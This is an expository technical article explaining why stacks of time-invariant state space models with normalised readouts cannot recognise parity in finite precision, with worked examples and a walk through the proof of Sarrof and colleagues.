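# What time-invariant state space models can and cannot compute in finite precision: the case of parity

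## State space models, parity and finite precision

A state space model (SSM) is a neural network for sequences such as text, audio or sensor readings. It reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the hidden state. At each step it multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the new element. The idea comes from Rudolf Kalman's work in control theory around 1960. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) made SSMs competitive in deep learning by introducing S4, an architecture designed for very long inputs. The main alternative is the transformer, the network behind most large language models. A transformer compares every element with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input length, while an SSM's grows roughly in proportion to the length. On Path-X,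 a benchmark task with inputs of 16,384 elements, S4 reached 88% accuracy, while all earlier models had done no better than chance.

Parity is the problem of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone, where the task is to say whether the switch is on or off at the end. One bit of memory is enough, however long the string is. But a large family of state space models, including S4, cannot solve parity for strings of arbitrary length when the computer has to round the numbers it works with.

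### The layer

Most SSM layers fit one template, which Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, use for their proofs:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t), \qquad z_t = \phi(h_t, x_t)$$

The vector $x_t$ is the input at position $t$. The hidden state $h_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, updated after each input from a fixed initial state $h_0$. The transition matrix $A(x_t)$, also called the gate, determines how much of the old state is kept and how it is transformed. The increment $B(x_t)$ is what the new input adds to the state. The function $\phi$ turns the state into the layer's output $z_t$.

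The update is linear in the hidden state. All the nonlinear processing happens in $\phi$, which is applied after the state update and whose output does not feed back into the same layer's recurrence. Older recurrent networks had a nonlinear function inside the recurrence, and it was not obvious that it could be removed without harm. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing a tanh recurrence with a linear one, with the rest of the network unchanged, raised accuracy on ListOps, a test of nested arithmetic-like expressions, from 43.9% to 50.4%. Linearity also makes it possible to process the whole sequence in parallel during training.

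In the template of Sarrof and colleagues, $\phi$ has an inner mixing step, a normalisation, and an outer mixing step. The mixing steps combine the coordinates of the state with one another and with the current input, either linearly or through gated units that multiply one linear combination by a squashed copy of another. The normalisation is usually RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become about (0.85, 1.13). This removes the vector's overall size, which keeps training stable and will be important for parity. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, keep the same recurrence but take $\phi$ to be a feedforward network built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, x)$. Results for one choice of $\phi$ may not hold for the other.

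A full model stacks several such layers. An embedding table converts each symbol of the input string into a vector for the bottom layer. The outputs $z_1, z_2, \dots$ of each layer are the inputs of the layer above, which has its own $A$, $B$ and $\phi$. A final function $\rho$ converts the top layer's last output into an answer, for instance 1 for "even" and 0 for "odd". Here, "readout" means either $\phi$ or $\rho$. Above the bottom layer, the input at position $t$ can depend on every symbol up to that position, so a proof about one layer does not automatically extend to a stack.

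### Time-invariant and selective layers

A layer is time-invariant if its transition matrix is the same at every step, so that $A(x_t)$ is just $A$. S4, its diagonal version S4D, and the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues are time-invariant. So is RetNet, which *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a successor to the transformer. What RetNet writes into the state and how it reads the state out depend on the current input, but the factor that multiplies the old state never changes.

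The best-known selective layer, from Gu and Dao's Mamba architecture (2023), computes the transition from the current input. Gu and Dao use "linear time invariance" more strictly than Sarrof and colleagues do, requiring the increment and the output map to be constant as well as the transition. The transition is what matters for parity, so the looser sense applies here, and a time-invariant layer may have any increment function $B(x_t)$.

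Fixing $A$ has a large practical benefit. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the first few states are

$$h_1 = B(x_1), \quad h_2 = A\,B(x_1) + B(x_2), \quad h_3 = A^2 B(x_1) + A\,B(x_2) + B(x_3),$$

and in general $h_t$ is the sum of the terms $A^{t-i}B(x_i)$. An input that arrived $k$ steps ago always carries the weight $A^k$, whatever came before it or since. Take a state with a single number, $A = 1/2$, and an increment of 1 for each 1 and nothing for each 0. After the string 1011 the state is $1/8 + 0 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.625$.

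A sum in which the weights depend only on distance is a convolution. In S4 the increment is a matrix $B$ times the input and the output is a matrix $C$ times the state, so the list of weights is $(CB, CAB, CA^2B, \dots)$. Gu, Goel and Ré compute this list once and apply it to the whole sequence with the fast Fourier transform, instead of stepping through the positions in order. When the model generates text one token at a time, it can use the recurrence, which needs only the current state. The two procedures give identical results over the real numbers. Merrill and colleagues note that the results may differ slightly in floating point, and one has to assume that the difference is negligible.

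A selective layer is no longer a convolution. The weight on an early input is now the product of all the transition matrices since, $A(x_t)\cdots A(x_{i+1})$, so it depends on the symbols after that input and is not fixed in advance. Gu and Dao gave up the convolution because fixed weights handle some simple tasks badly, and they wrote a fast parallel algorithm for the recurrence itself. In selective copying, for example, a model must reproduce marked tokens that lie at random distances from one another and ignore the filler between them. Weights that depend only on distance cannot separate the tokens from the filler.

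### Why the matrix can be diagonal

Proofs about time-invariant layers nearly always assume that $A$ is diagonal, meaning that each coordinate of the state evolves on its own:

$$h_{t,j} = \lambda_j\,h_{t-1,j} + b_j(x_t).$$

The assumption loses little generality, because the choice of coordinates for the hidden state is arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $V$, we can track $V^{-1}h_t$ instead of $h_t$. The transition matrix becomes $V^{-1}AV$, and the outputs stay the same if we replace $B$ with $V^{-1}B$ and $C$ with $CV$. When the columns of $V$ are eigenvectors of $A$, the new transition matrix is diagonal and its entries $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues. Some matrices have too few eigenvectors for this, but they are rare. As Orvieto and colleagues recall, any square matrix can be made diagonalisable by an arbitrarily small change to its entries.

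However, the entries may be complex numbers. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) rotates the plane by a quarter turn, so no real vector keeps its direction, and the eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. A complex gate can be written as $\lambda = r e^{i\theta}$. Multiplying a number by $\lambda$ scales it by $r$ and rotates it by the angle $\theta$. The LRU learns $r$ and $\theta$ directly and keeps $r$ below 1 so that the state cannot grow without bound. A gate has a rational angle if $\theta$ is a rational fraction of a full turn, as it is for $i$ (a quarter turn) and −1 (a half turn). Multiplying a number by such a gate enough times returns it to its original direction.

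Diagonal matrices work well in practice. Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, matched S4's performance on long-sequence benchmarks and speech classification with purely diagonal transitions. S4 itself uses a diagonal matrix plus a small correction, because the matrix it starts from is diagonalisable in exact arithmetic but requires a $V$ with entries as large as $2^{4N/3}$ for a state of size $N$. With $N = 64$ that is about $2^{85}$, too large for ordinary floating-point calculations to give usable results. A diagonal layer and its non-diagonal equivalent therefore compute the same function over the real numbers but can behave differently on a machine that rounds after every step.

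### Parity as a language

In formal language theory, a yes-or-no question about strings is represented by the set of strings for which the answer is yes, called a language. Parity is the language of all bit strings with an even number of 1s. A model recognises a language if it outputs 1 for every string in the language and 0 for every other string. It must do this at all lengths with the same weights, number of layers and hidden state width. Otherwise the question would be nearly trivial, since a big enough network could store the answers for all strings of up to, say, 50 symbols. Because of this condition, an impossibility result shows that a given model fails at some length, but not whether that length is 60 or 60 million.

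Sarrof and colleagues also study a task closer to language modelling, in which the model must list the symbols that could come next at each position. A model that can do this needs only one more layer to recognise the language. If state space models cannot recognise a language, they cannot do the prediction task for it either, so Sarrof and colleagues prove their negative results for recognition.

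The simplest machine that recognises parity is a finite automaton. Such a machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol, and a set of accepting states. For parity two states are enough:

```
start --> [EVEN] --1--> [ODD]
            ^             |
            +------1------+

A 0 leaves the state as it is. EVEN is the accepting state.
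```

On the string 1011 the automaton starts in EVEN. The first 1 takes it to ODD, the 0 leaves it there, the next 1 takes it back to EVEN, and the last 1 takes it to ODD. ODD is not an accepting state, so the automaton rejects 1011, which has three 1s.

An ordinary recurrent network can simulate this automaton exactly. The network's update is $h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, with the nonlinear function $f$ inside the loop. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision networks of this kind recognise exactly the languages that finite automata recognise, and that with ReLU units, one hidden unit per pair of state and symbol is enough. Parity has two states and two symbols, so four units are enough. For example, the unit for the pair (EVEN, 1) should output 1 if the automaton was in EVEN and the current symbol is 1, and 0 otherwise. To do this, it adds up the previous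 values of all the units whose pair leads into EVEN, adds 1 if the current symbol is 1, subtracts 1, and applies the ReLU. The other three units work the same way. Every hidden value is exactly 0 or 1, so rounding errors don't build up, however long the input is.

This works because the effect of a 1 depends on the current state. It switches EVEN off if EVEN was on, and on if it was off. In a time-invariant linear layer, the effect of a 1 does not depend on the state. Replacing a 0 by a 1 at position $t$ changes the state $h_t$ by the same vector, $B(1) - B(0)$, whether the number of earlier 1s is even or odd. Any flipping must therefore come from the readout, or from a transition that depends on the input, such as one that multiplies the state by −1 at every 1.

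### Regular and star-free languages

Parity is a regular language, meaning that some finite automaton recognises it. Regular expressions describe the same class of languages. A star in a regular expression means "repeat any number of times, including none", so parity can be written as $(0^*10^*1)^*0^*$, which matches pairs of 1s with any number of 0s in between.

A regular language is star-free if it can be described without the star, using only single symbols, the empty string, the empty set, concatenation, and the operations "and", "or" and "not". The language $(01)^*$, which contains 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, is star-free even though this notation uses a star. A string belongs to it if it is empty, or if it begins with 0, ends with 1, and contains neither 00 nor 11. "Begins with 0" can be written without a star because it means 0 followed by any string, and the set of all strings is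 the complement of the empty set.

No such rewriting exists for parity. McNaughton and Papert showed in 1971 that a regular language fails to be star-free exactly when recognising it requires counting modulo some number, and parity, which requires counting modulo 2, is the simplest case. The language $(11)^*$, which consists of even-length strings of 1s, is also not star-free, but it is easier to recognise. A model that recognises parity also recognises $(11)^*$ when given only 1s. The converse may fail, because the input for $(11)^*$ never varies and a model can recognise it by alternating between two values at each step, regardless of the input.

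### What "finite precision" means

If a computer could store real numbers exactly, a layer whose state is a single number could record its entire input. One such layer multiplies its state by 1/4 at every step, then adds 1/4 for a 0 or 1/2 for a 1. In base 4, the state then lists the input with the latest symbol first, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 2 for a 1, so the input 1011 gives 0.2212. Every string has its own number, so a readout that can be any function can recognize any language, including languages that no computer program can decide. Sarrof and colleagues set infinite precision aside because it makes the question of what the model can compute trivial. Real hardware is also much less precise. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a similar encoding, which divides by four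 at every step, fills a 32-bit number after roughly 15 symbols.

Sarrof and colleagues use a milder restriction. Each number has $p$ bits after the binary point, where $p$ is a constant such as 8, and as many bits before the point as it needs. They credit this notion to Weiss and colleagues, who do not state it in those terms but rely on something like it. The main result of Weiss and colleagues is that the LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, can count without limit while the closely related GRU cannot, and unlimited counting requires an integer part with no fixed bound. Under this notion, a time-invariant layer with the gate 1 can store the exact number of 1s in a string of any length. The last binary digit of that number gives the parity, so the model can compute parity if its readout can extract that digit.

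Other work gives each number a fixed total of bits. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) defines fixed precision this way, as do Alsmann and colleagues, who add that a result too large for the format is set to the largest value the format allows. A hidden state of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each then has at most $2^{bd}$ different values. A model with finitely many states is a finite automaton, so it can recognise only regular languages, as *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) concludes for SSMs. This bound does not rule out parity, because parity needs only two states and even a small SSM has far more. If such a model fails, the cause must lie in how it can move between its states and how it reads them out.

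Log precision falls in between. Merrill and colleagues let the number of bits grow as $c \log n$, where $n$ is the input length and $c$ is a constant. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to count the symbols but far too few to store them. The notion comes from research on transformers, where a fixed number of bits is too restrictive because it prevents a transformer from averaging evenly over a long input.

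Some papers use "finite precision" to mean that the integer part is bounded and others don't, which explains some of the apparent disagreements about what SSMs can do. The central result assumes no such bound. Sarrof and colleagues proved that a stack of time-invariant layers with normalised readouts and $p$ fractional bits cannot recognise parity at every input length if every diagonal gate has a rational angle.

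## How a fixed transition drives the hidden state, and why the readout loses parity

With a diagonal transition matrix, the coordinates of the hidden state do not interact, so a layer whose state is a single number is enough to show how the failure arises. Let $A$ be the gate of that layer, real or complex, and let the input be a string of ones. The increment is then the same at every step, say $\beta = B(1)$. The update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + \beta$ has the solution

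$$h_t = A^t\,(h_0 - h^*) + h^* \ \text{ with } \ h^* = \frac{\beta}{1-A} \quad (A \neq 1), \qquad h_t = h_0 + t\beta \quad (A = 1).$$

A state at $h^*$ stays there, and each step multiplies the distance from $h^*$ by $A$. Starting from 0 with $\beta = 1$, setting $A = 1/2$ gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on, approaching 2. Setting $A = 1$ gives 1, 2, 3, and $A = 2$ gives 1, 3, 7. All three sequences keep increasing, whereas the parity of a growing string of ones changes at every step.

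On a string of ones, a layer with the negative gate $A = -1$ has a state that runs 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the parity of the number of ones so far. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, on such a string, the rounded state of a layer with real, non-negative eigenvalues eventually stops changing, while negative eigenvalues allow it to alternate between two values for ever. An input must contain some zeros to make a layer with a negative gate fail.

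### Repeating a block

Take a string $v_1 \dots v_W$ and feed it to the layer over and over. During one repetition the layer multiplies its old state by $A$ a total of $W$ times and adds $W$ increments, so the states at the ends of successive blocks satisfy

$$h_{(t+1)W} = A^W h_{tW} + c, \qquad c = A^{W-1}B(v_1) + A^{W-2}B(v_2) + \dots + B(v_W).$$

This has the same form as the update for constant input, with $A^W$ in place of $A$ and $c$ in place of $\beta$.

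Let the block be a 1 followed by $W-1$ zeros. Each block contains a single 1, so the parity flips from one block end to the next. For the state to flip with it between two distinct values $p$ and $q$, we would need $q = A^W p + c$ and $p = A^W q + c$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $A^W = -1$. In a time-invariant layer, $A^W$ depends only on the block's length, not on its symbols. If the gate has a rational angle, we can therefore choose a length for which $A^W$ is real and non-negative, so the state cannot alternate in this way. A selective layer with the gate −1 for a 1 and the gate 1 for a 0 avoids this problem because its multiplier over the block is −1 at every length.

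Write $a$ for $A^W$, now real and non-negative. After $T$ blocks the state is

$$h_{TW} = a^T h_0 + c\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}).$$

*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Shakerinava et al., 2025) includes the first term so that the argument also covers models that learn their initial state. How the hidden state then evolves depends on $a$.

If $a < 1$, the first term tends to 0 and the sum tends to $c/(1-a)$. For example, the gate $A = i/2$ rotates the state by a quarter turn and halves it at each step, so $a = 1/16$ for blocks of length four. If an input of 1 adds 1 to the state and an input of 0 adds nothing, then $c = (i/2)^3 = -i/8$ and the limit is $-2i/15$. Each block divides the state's distance from this limit by 16.

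If $a = 1$, the state after $T$ blocks is $h_0 + Tc$, which grows linearly unless $c = 0$. For example, with the gate $A = i$, the same increments and the block 1000, the state goes through 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$ in the first block and is $-iT$ after $T$ blocks. If $c = 0$, every block ends in the state in which it began. With $A = -1$, the block 10 and an increment of 1 for both symbols, the state runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and records only whether the position is odd or even.

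If $a > 1$, the state's distance from the fixed point $c/(1-a)$ grows exponentially, as $a^T$ times its initial value, unless the layer starts exactly on the fixed point. Some architectures exclude $a > 1$. The LRU, for example, keeps the size of its gates below 1.

So the states at the block ends either stay fixed or move in one direction along a straight line in the complex plane. The same is true at any other fixed position in the block, with a different constant $c$. Between block ends, the state may move around a lot.

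The repeated block that exposes the failure depends on the gate. The layer with $A = -1$ that adds 1 when the input is 1 and nothing when it is 0 computes parity correctly on all strings of ones. It is also correct on 100100100…, where the states at the block ends are 1, 0, 1, 0. It fails on 101010…, because the two multiplications by −1 in each block cancel. A test on a few families of inputs could easily miss the problem.

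In the growing cases, the state still contains the parity. If the state after $T$ blocks is $-T$, each $T$ gives a different state, and parity is lost only if a later step discards it. Khavari and colleagues, like Grazzi and colleagues, assume that the computer can represent only finitely many numbers. A growing state then ends up at the largest or smallest of them, and no readout can recover the parity. Sarrof and colleagues put no bound on the integer part, so in their setting the loss has to occur in the readout.

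### Mixing and normalisation

Their readout mixes the coordinates of the state, normalises the resulting vector, and then mixes again. Each coordinate $j$ has its own multiplier $a_j$, but we can sample all the coordinates at the ends of the same blocks.

A linear mixing step produces sums of constants, multiples of $T$ and multiples of powers $a_j^T$. The largest terms may cancel. For example, if two coordinates are $T + 3$ and $T$, their difference is 3. But what remains has the same form, and its fastest-growing term eventually outweighs all the others combined. Grazzi and colleagues prove this by dividing the sum by that term and showing that the other terms then go to zero. The sum therefore eventually has a fixed sign, and it either converges or diverges to plus or minus infinity.

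Gated units multiply two such sums. A GLU computes $u\,\sigma(v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are linear combinations of the coordinates and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1. If $v$ diverges, $\sigma(v)$ saturates at 0 or 1, and if $v$ converges, so does $\sigma(v)$. A SwiGLU replaces $\sigma(v)$ with $v\,\sigma(\kappa v)$ for some constant $\kappa$. With $\kappa > 0$, this is close to $v$ when $v$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $v$ is large and negative. Two combinations that both grow like $T$ then give a product that grows like $T^2$, and a growing one times a shrinking one can give something like $T/2^T$, which goes to zero. Sarrof and colleagues check these combinations and find new rates of growth and decay, but no sequence that keeps alternating.

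Normalisation then removes the growth. RMSNorm divides a vector with $d$ entries by its Euclidean length and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{d}$. Suppose the mixed vector is $(3T^2, -4T^2, 500T, 7)$. For large $T$ its length is about $5T^2$, so dividing by the length gives a vector close to $(0.6, -0.8, 0, 0)$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives $(1.2, -1.6, 0, 0)$. As $T$ grows, the fastest-growing entries approach fixed values and the others approach zero. These limits are the same for even and odd $T$.

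If all the entries converge, the normalised vector also converges, unless they all converge to zero, which makes the divisor tend to zero. Sarrof and colleagues avoid this in one of their constructions by adding a coordinate that is always 1. The second mixing step is continuous, so it maps a converging sequence to another converging sequence. When the input repeats a block, the layer's output at the block ends therefore tends to a single limit.

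### Why rounding finishes the job

A converging sequence can still take a new value at every step, and in exact arithmetic an arbitrary final function could map those values to different outputs. But rounding to $p$ fractional bits divides the number line into short intervals and stores every number in an interval as the same value. Once the sequence is close enough to its limit to stay within one interval, the stored value no longer changes.

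With a gate of 1/2 and an input of all ones, the exact state after $t$ ones is $2 - 2^{1-t}$. Storing it with 8 fractional bits rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/256. The ninth state is 511/256, the tenth is halfway between 511/256 and 2, and every state from the eleventh on rounds to 2. A readout that receives only the rounded state therefore gives the same answer for every string of 11 or more ones, whether the count is odd or even.

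If the computer instead rounds down, dropping the extra digits, the limit 2 lies on the boundary between two intervals. The states approach 2 from below and never reach it, so they stay in the lower interval, and the stored value remains constant at 511/256 even though the limit is 2.

The side from which the state approaches its limit matters. With a gate of −1/2 and an increment of 3 for each 1, a string of ones produces the states 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, alternately above and below the limit of 2. If the computer keeps the exact state and rounds down only when it reads it out, it eventually gets 2 after every odd number of ones and 511/256 after every even number. The rounded values give the parity of the string's length at every step, even though the states converge. The proof by Grazzi and colleagues therefore establishes that the sequence lies on one side of its limit from some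 point on. Block sampling guarantees the same for the state, because a non-negative multiplier cannot move it across its fixed point.

Sarrof and colleagues infer from convergence alone that the rounded values eventually become constant, but this inference requires the readout's output, as well as the state, to approach its limit from one side. G. H. Hardy showed in 1910 that a real function built from its variable with arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms is eventually monotone. The mixing and normalisation steps above, applied to states at the ends of blocks, give functions of $T$ of this kind. Each output coordinate therefore eventually approaches its limit from one side, and its rounded value becomes constant.

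Everything above assumes that a value is computed exactly and then rounded once. Alsmann and colleagues give a different argument for machines that round after every operation. It applies to non-negative gates and assumes that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. When the input repeats one symbol, the state then either never decreases or never increases, and because it can take only finitely many values, it eventually stops changing.

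### A count that grows and disappears

The layer with $A = -1$ is an example of the growing case. At each step it negates its state and adds the input bit. Starting from 0, it reads the string 10 repeated $T$ times. The first 1 takes the state to 1, and the 0 takes it to $-1$. The next 1 gives $1 + 1 = 2$, and the next 0 gives $-2$. After $T$ blocks the state is $-T$, which matches the recurrence with $a = 1$ and $c = -1$.

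Normalising this number on its own would leave only its sign. To give the readout a better chance, let the mixing step append a constant 1, so that the vector is $(-T, 1)$. Dividing by the Euclidean length $\sqrt{T^2+1}$ and rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives:

| Number of ones, $T$ | Parity | Normalised vector | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | even | (−0.99846, 0.05547) | (−1, 14/256) |
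| 19 | odd | (−0.99862, 0.05256) | (−1, 13/256) |
| 20 | even | (−0.99875, 0.04994) | (−1, 13/256) |
| 21 | odd | (−0.99887, 0.04757) | (−1, 12/256) |
| 511 | odd | (−0.999998, 0.001957) | (−1, 1/256) |
| 512 | even | (−0.999998, 0.001953) | (−1, 0) |
| 513 | odd | (−0.999998, 0.001949) | (−1, 0) |

Up to 18 ones, each count has its own vector, so a large enough lookup table could give the correct parity for all of them. The strings with 19 and 20 ones are the first to produce the same vector. Any function applied to that vector gives both strings the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The vector is the same for every count from 171 to 511, and it is (−1, 0) for every count from 512 on.

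More bits only postpone this. The second coordinate is about $1/T$ and changes by about $1/T^2$ from one count to the next, so with $p$ fractional bits, consecutive counts begin to round to the same value when $T$ is around $2^{p/2}$. The vector reaches its final value at $T = 2^{p+1}$. With 16 fractional bits, collisions begin after a few hundred ones, and the vector is constant from 131,072 on. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$, as RMSNorm would do here, shifts these thresholds slightly.

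### Reading parity off an exact counter

A layer with gate 1 and an unbounded integer part can store the exact number of ones in a string of any length. In 32-bit floating point, however, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, as Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, and a counter that adds 1 at a time gets stuck. Even when the layer stores the exact count, the readout still has to determine whether that number is even or odd.

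If the readout normalises, the table above already shows why it loses parity, leaving only a minus sign to account for. The final function $\rho$ comes after the normalisation, so it receives the same rounded vector for all large counts. Sarrof and colleagues allow $\rho$ to be any function, so without the normalisation it could compute parity directly from the counter. The proof therefore needs the normalisation or some other limit on the readout.

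One such limit is to use an ordinary feedforward ReLU network without normalisation, as Alsmann and colleagues do. With the current symbol held fixed, the network's output is a function $f(n)$ of the count $n$, and its graph is made of straight pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used the number of pieces to limit what networks of a given size can do. A single ReLU has two pieces. Adding two functions with $k$ and $l$ pieces gives at most $k + l$, and composing them gives at most $kl$. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, combine these rules to bound the number of pieces for a whole network by $2^L$ times the product of the widths of all layers except the last. Here $L$ is the number of layers, and the input counts as a layer of width 1. A network with two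 hidden layers of ten units and one output has $L = 3$, which gives at most $8 \times 1 \times 10 \times 10 = 800$ pieces.

To give 1 for even counts and 0 for odd ones, $f$ must fall as the count goes from 0 to 1, rise from 1 to 2, fall from 2 to 3, and so on. No straight piece both rises and falls, so each change needs its own piece. The network with 800 pieces can therefore manage at most 800 changes and must make a mistake by the time the count reaches 801. The same argument holds if the answer is read off a threshold, such as "even if $f$ is above 1/2". A larger network can be correct up to a higher count, but any fixed network has a last breakpoint, after which the graph is a single straight line and the answer can change at most once more. Gated units have no breakpoints, but by Hardy's theorem $f$ is still eventually monotone, so it cannot alternate forever.

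Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, study networks that add $m$ numbers and return the remainder after division by $p$, which is parity when $p = 2$. The input lists how often each number occurs, which is what a set of gate-1 counters would store. For parity, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms needs at least $(m-2)/4$ hidden units to be right on all strings of length $m$, so strings of length 1,002 require at least 250 units.

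No network of this type, whatever its width, can classify every string correctly at both an even length and an odd length. Without biases, a ReLU network's scores for a string of $m$ ones are $m$ times its scores for a single 1. The same answer therefore scores highest for every $m$, so the network classifies all strings of ones as even or all of them as odd. Its answer depends on the direction of the input and not on its size, which is the same loss that normalisation causes.

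A single cosine unit, by contrast, can turn an exact count into parity at every length, because the periodic function $\cos(\pi h)$ is 1 at every even whole number and −1 at every odd one. Huang and Li prove the corresponding result for every $p$, showing that two sine units with biases are enough for all lengths at once. In their experiments, sine networks kept nearly perfect accuracy on sequences far longer than those in training, while ReLU networks fell to chance. Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, saw the same contrast on a simpler task, training small networks on points from a sine curve. ReLU and tanh networks fitted the points but did not continue the wave beyond them, while a network whose units add a squared sine to their input did.

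The cosine must receive the exact count, and its period must be exact too. If the count is normalised first, the cosine's input converges, so its output does too. If the model stores $\pi$ as a weight with 8 fractional bits, the stored value, 3.140625, is about 0.00097 too small. Multiplying by the count scales up this error, so the cosine has the wrong sign from 1,624 to 4,869 ones, and after that right and wrong stretches of similar length alternate. To be correct for every count, the readout needs a function with the period 2 built in, or another way to compute the remainder after division by 2.

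Allowing periodic readouts is a strong assumption. Huang and Li recall that functions of the form "the sign of $\sin(ax)$", with one adjustable number $a$, have infinite VC dimension on the whole numbers, which means that there are arbitrarily large finite sets of whole numbers on which a suitable $a$ produces any desired pattern of yes and no. With such a readout, the recurrence would have to compute very little. The architectures that Sarrof and colleagues survey build their readouts from linear maps, GLU, SwiGLU or similar smooth units, and normalisation, none of which is periodic. The impossibility result for parity applies to fixed transitions combined with readouts of this kind.

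## The proof that stacked time-invariant layers fail on parity

If the input repeats a block of suitable length, a single time-invariant layer eventually gives the same output after every block, and the parity of the number of blocks is lost. This argument doesn't cover stacked layers, because a second layer has its own gates and receives the first layer's outputs at every position, so it might recover the lost parity. Theorem 13 of Sarrof and colleagues shows that no stack of time-invariant layers recognises parity at arbitrary input lengths with finite precision, even with complex gates, as long as every entry of every layer's diagonal matrix $A$ has an angle that is a rational fraction of a full turn. The depth, the width and the increment functions can be anything, but they must stay fixed as the input grows. As in the previous section, the theorem assumes normalised readouts, $p$ fractional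 bits and no limit on the integer part.

### Choosing the string

The proof cannot use a string of ones, because a layer with the gate −1 can track its parity. Khavari and colleagues extend this to counting modulo any number $m$. The state starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by the gate $e^{2\pi i/m}$ and adds nothing. The state returns to 1 every $m$ steps, so it records the length of the string modulo $m$ without using the input.

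The proof therefore needs a string that also contains zeros, spaced to suit the gates. Write each gate as $A_j = r_j e^{2\pi i q_j}$ with $r_j \ge 0$ and $q_j$ a fraction. The whole stack has finitely many gates, so the fractions have a common denominator $W$. Then $Wq_j$ is a whole number for every gate in every layer, and

$$A_j^W = r_j^W e^{2\pi i W q_j} = r_j^W \ge 0.$$

For a stack with gates at a half, a third and a quarter of a turn, $W = 12$ works. If all the gates are real, $W = 2$ works for any depth and any gate sizes.

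The input is $(10^{W-1})^T$, which repeats the block from the previous section $T$ times and so has the same parity as $T$. The same $W$ must work for every layer, because all the layers process the same string.

### Induction over the layers

The claim is that each layer's output eventually repeats with period $W$. That is, for each position $i$ in the block, the output $z^{(k)}_{tW+i}$ of layer $k$ stops changing once $t$ is large enough.

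For the embedded input, which we can call layer 0, this is true from the start. Now suppose it is true of layer $k-1$ from some time $T_0$ on. After $T_0$, layer $k$ receives the same $W$ vectors over and over, and each coordinate of its state satisfies

$$h_{(t+1)W+i} = A^W h_{tW+i} + c_i,$$

where $c_i$ combines the increments from the last $W$ steps and no longer depends on $t$. This is the block recurrence of the previous section, with a real, non-negative multiplier. At position $i$ the state converges or moves off along a straight line in the complex plane, and after mixing, normalisation and rounding the output at that position becomes constant. There are only $W$ positions, so from some time on the outputs at all of them are constant, and the claim holds for layer $k$.

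The vector $z_{TW}$ at the top of the stack is then the same for all large $T$. The final function $\rho$ therefore gives the same answer for $T$ blocks and $T+1$ blocks, and one of those answers is wrong.

The proof uses rounding at every layer. Without it, the second layer would receive a sequence that approaches a repeating pattern but never reaches it, and a gate of 1 could add up the deviations. Deviations of size $1/T$, for example, have a sum that grows like $\log T$. With rounding, the pattern is exact from $T_0$ on, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

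Two layers with the gate −1 illustrate the induction. The first layer adds the input bit, as in the earlier example. On the input 101010…, its state in block $T$ is $T$ after the 1 and $-T$ after the 0. If we append a constant 1, normalise and round to 8 fractional bits, the first coordinate of the output is exactly 1 after each 1 and −1 after each 0 from the sixteenth block on. The second layer adds this coordinate to its negated state, so during each of these blocks a state $h$ becomes $-h+1$ and then $h-1-1 = h-2$. The state falls by 2 per block whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, and the second layer's normalisation then removes the growth.

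Sarrof and colleagues' derivation contains a small error. It treats the contribution of the inputs before $T_0$ as constant, but each block multiplies that contribution by $r^W$, so it is constant only if $r = 1$. Khavari and colleagues avoid the problem by counting time from $T_0$ and treating the state at that point as the initial state $h_0$. This state contributes a term $r^{tW}h_0$, which may shrink or grow but keeps its direction, so the conclusion still holds. Their version also covers skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the output. These don't help, because the input they carry already repeats with period $W$. Khavari and colleagues use the same string in their argument against stacks that also contain Mamba layers.

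### Failure at some length and success up to a fixed length

The theorem guarantees that every model of this kind fails on some string, but that string may be very long. Gates at 1/7, 1/11 and 1/13 of a turn require blocks of 1,001 symbols. The layers also need time to settle, and a gate of size 0.999 takes about 6,200 steps to shrink a distance of 1 to 1/512, which is too small to register with 8 fractional bits. These delays add up because the induction handles the layers one after another. The proof does not look for the shortest failing string, so much shorter ones may exist.

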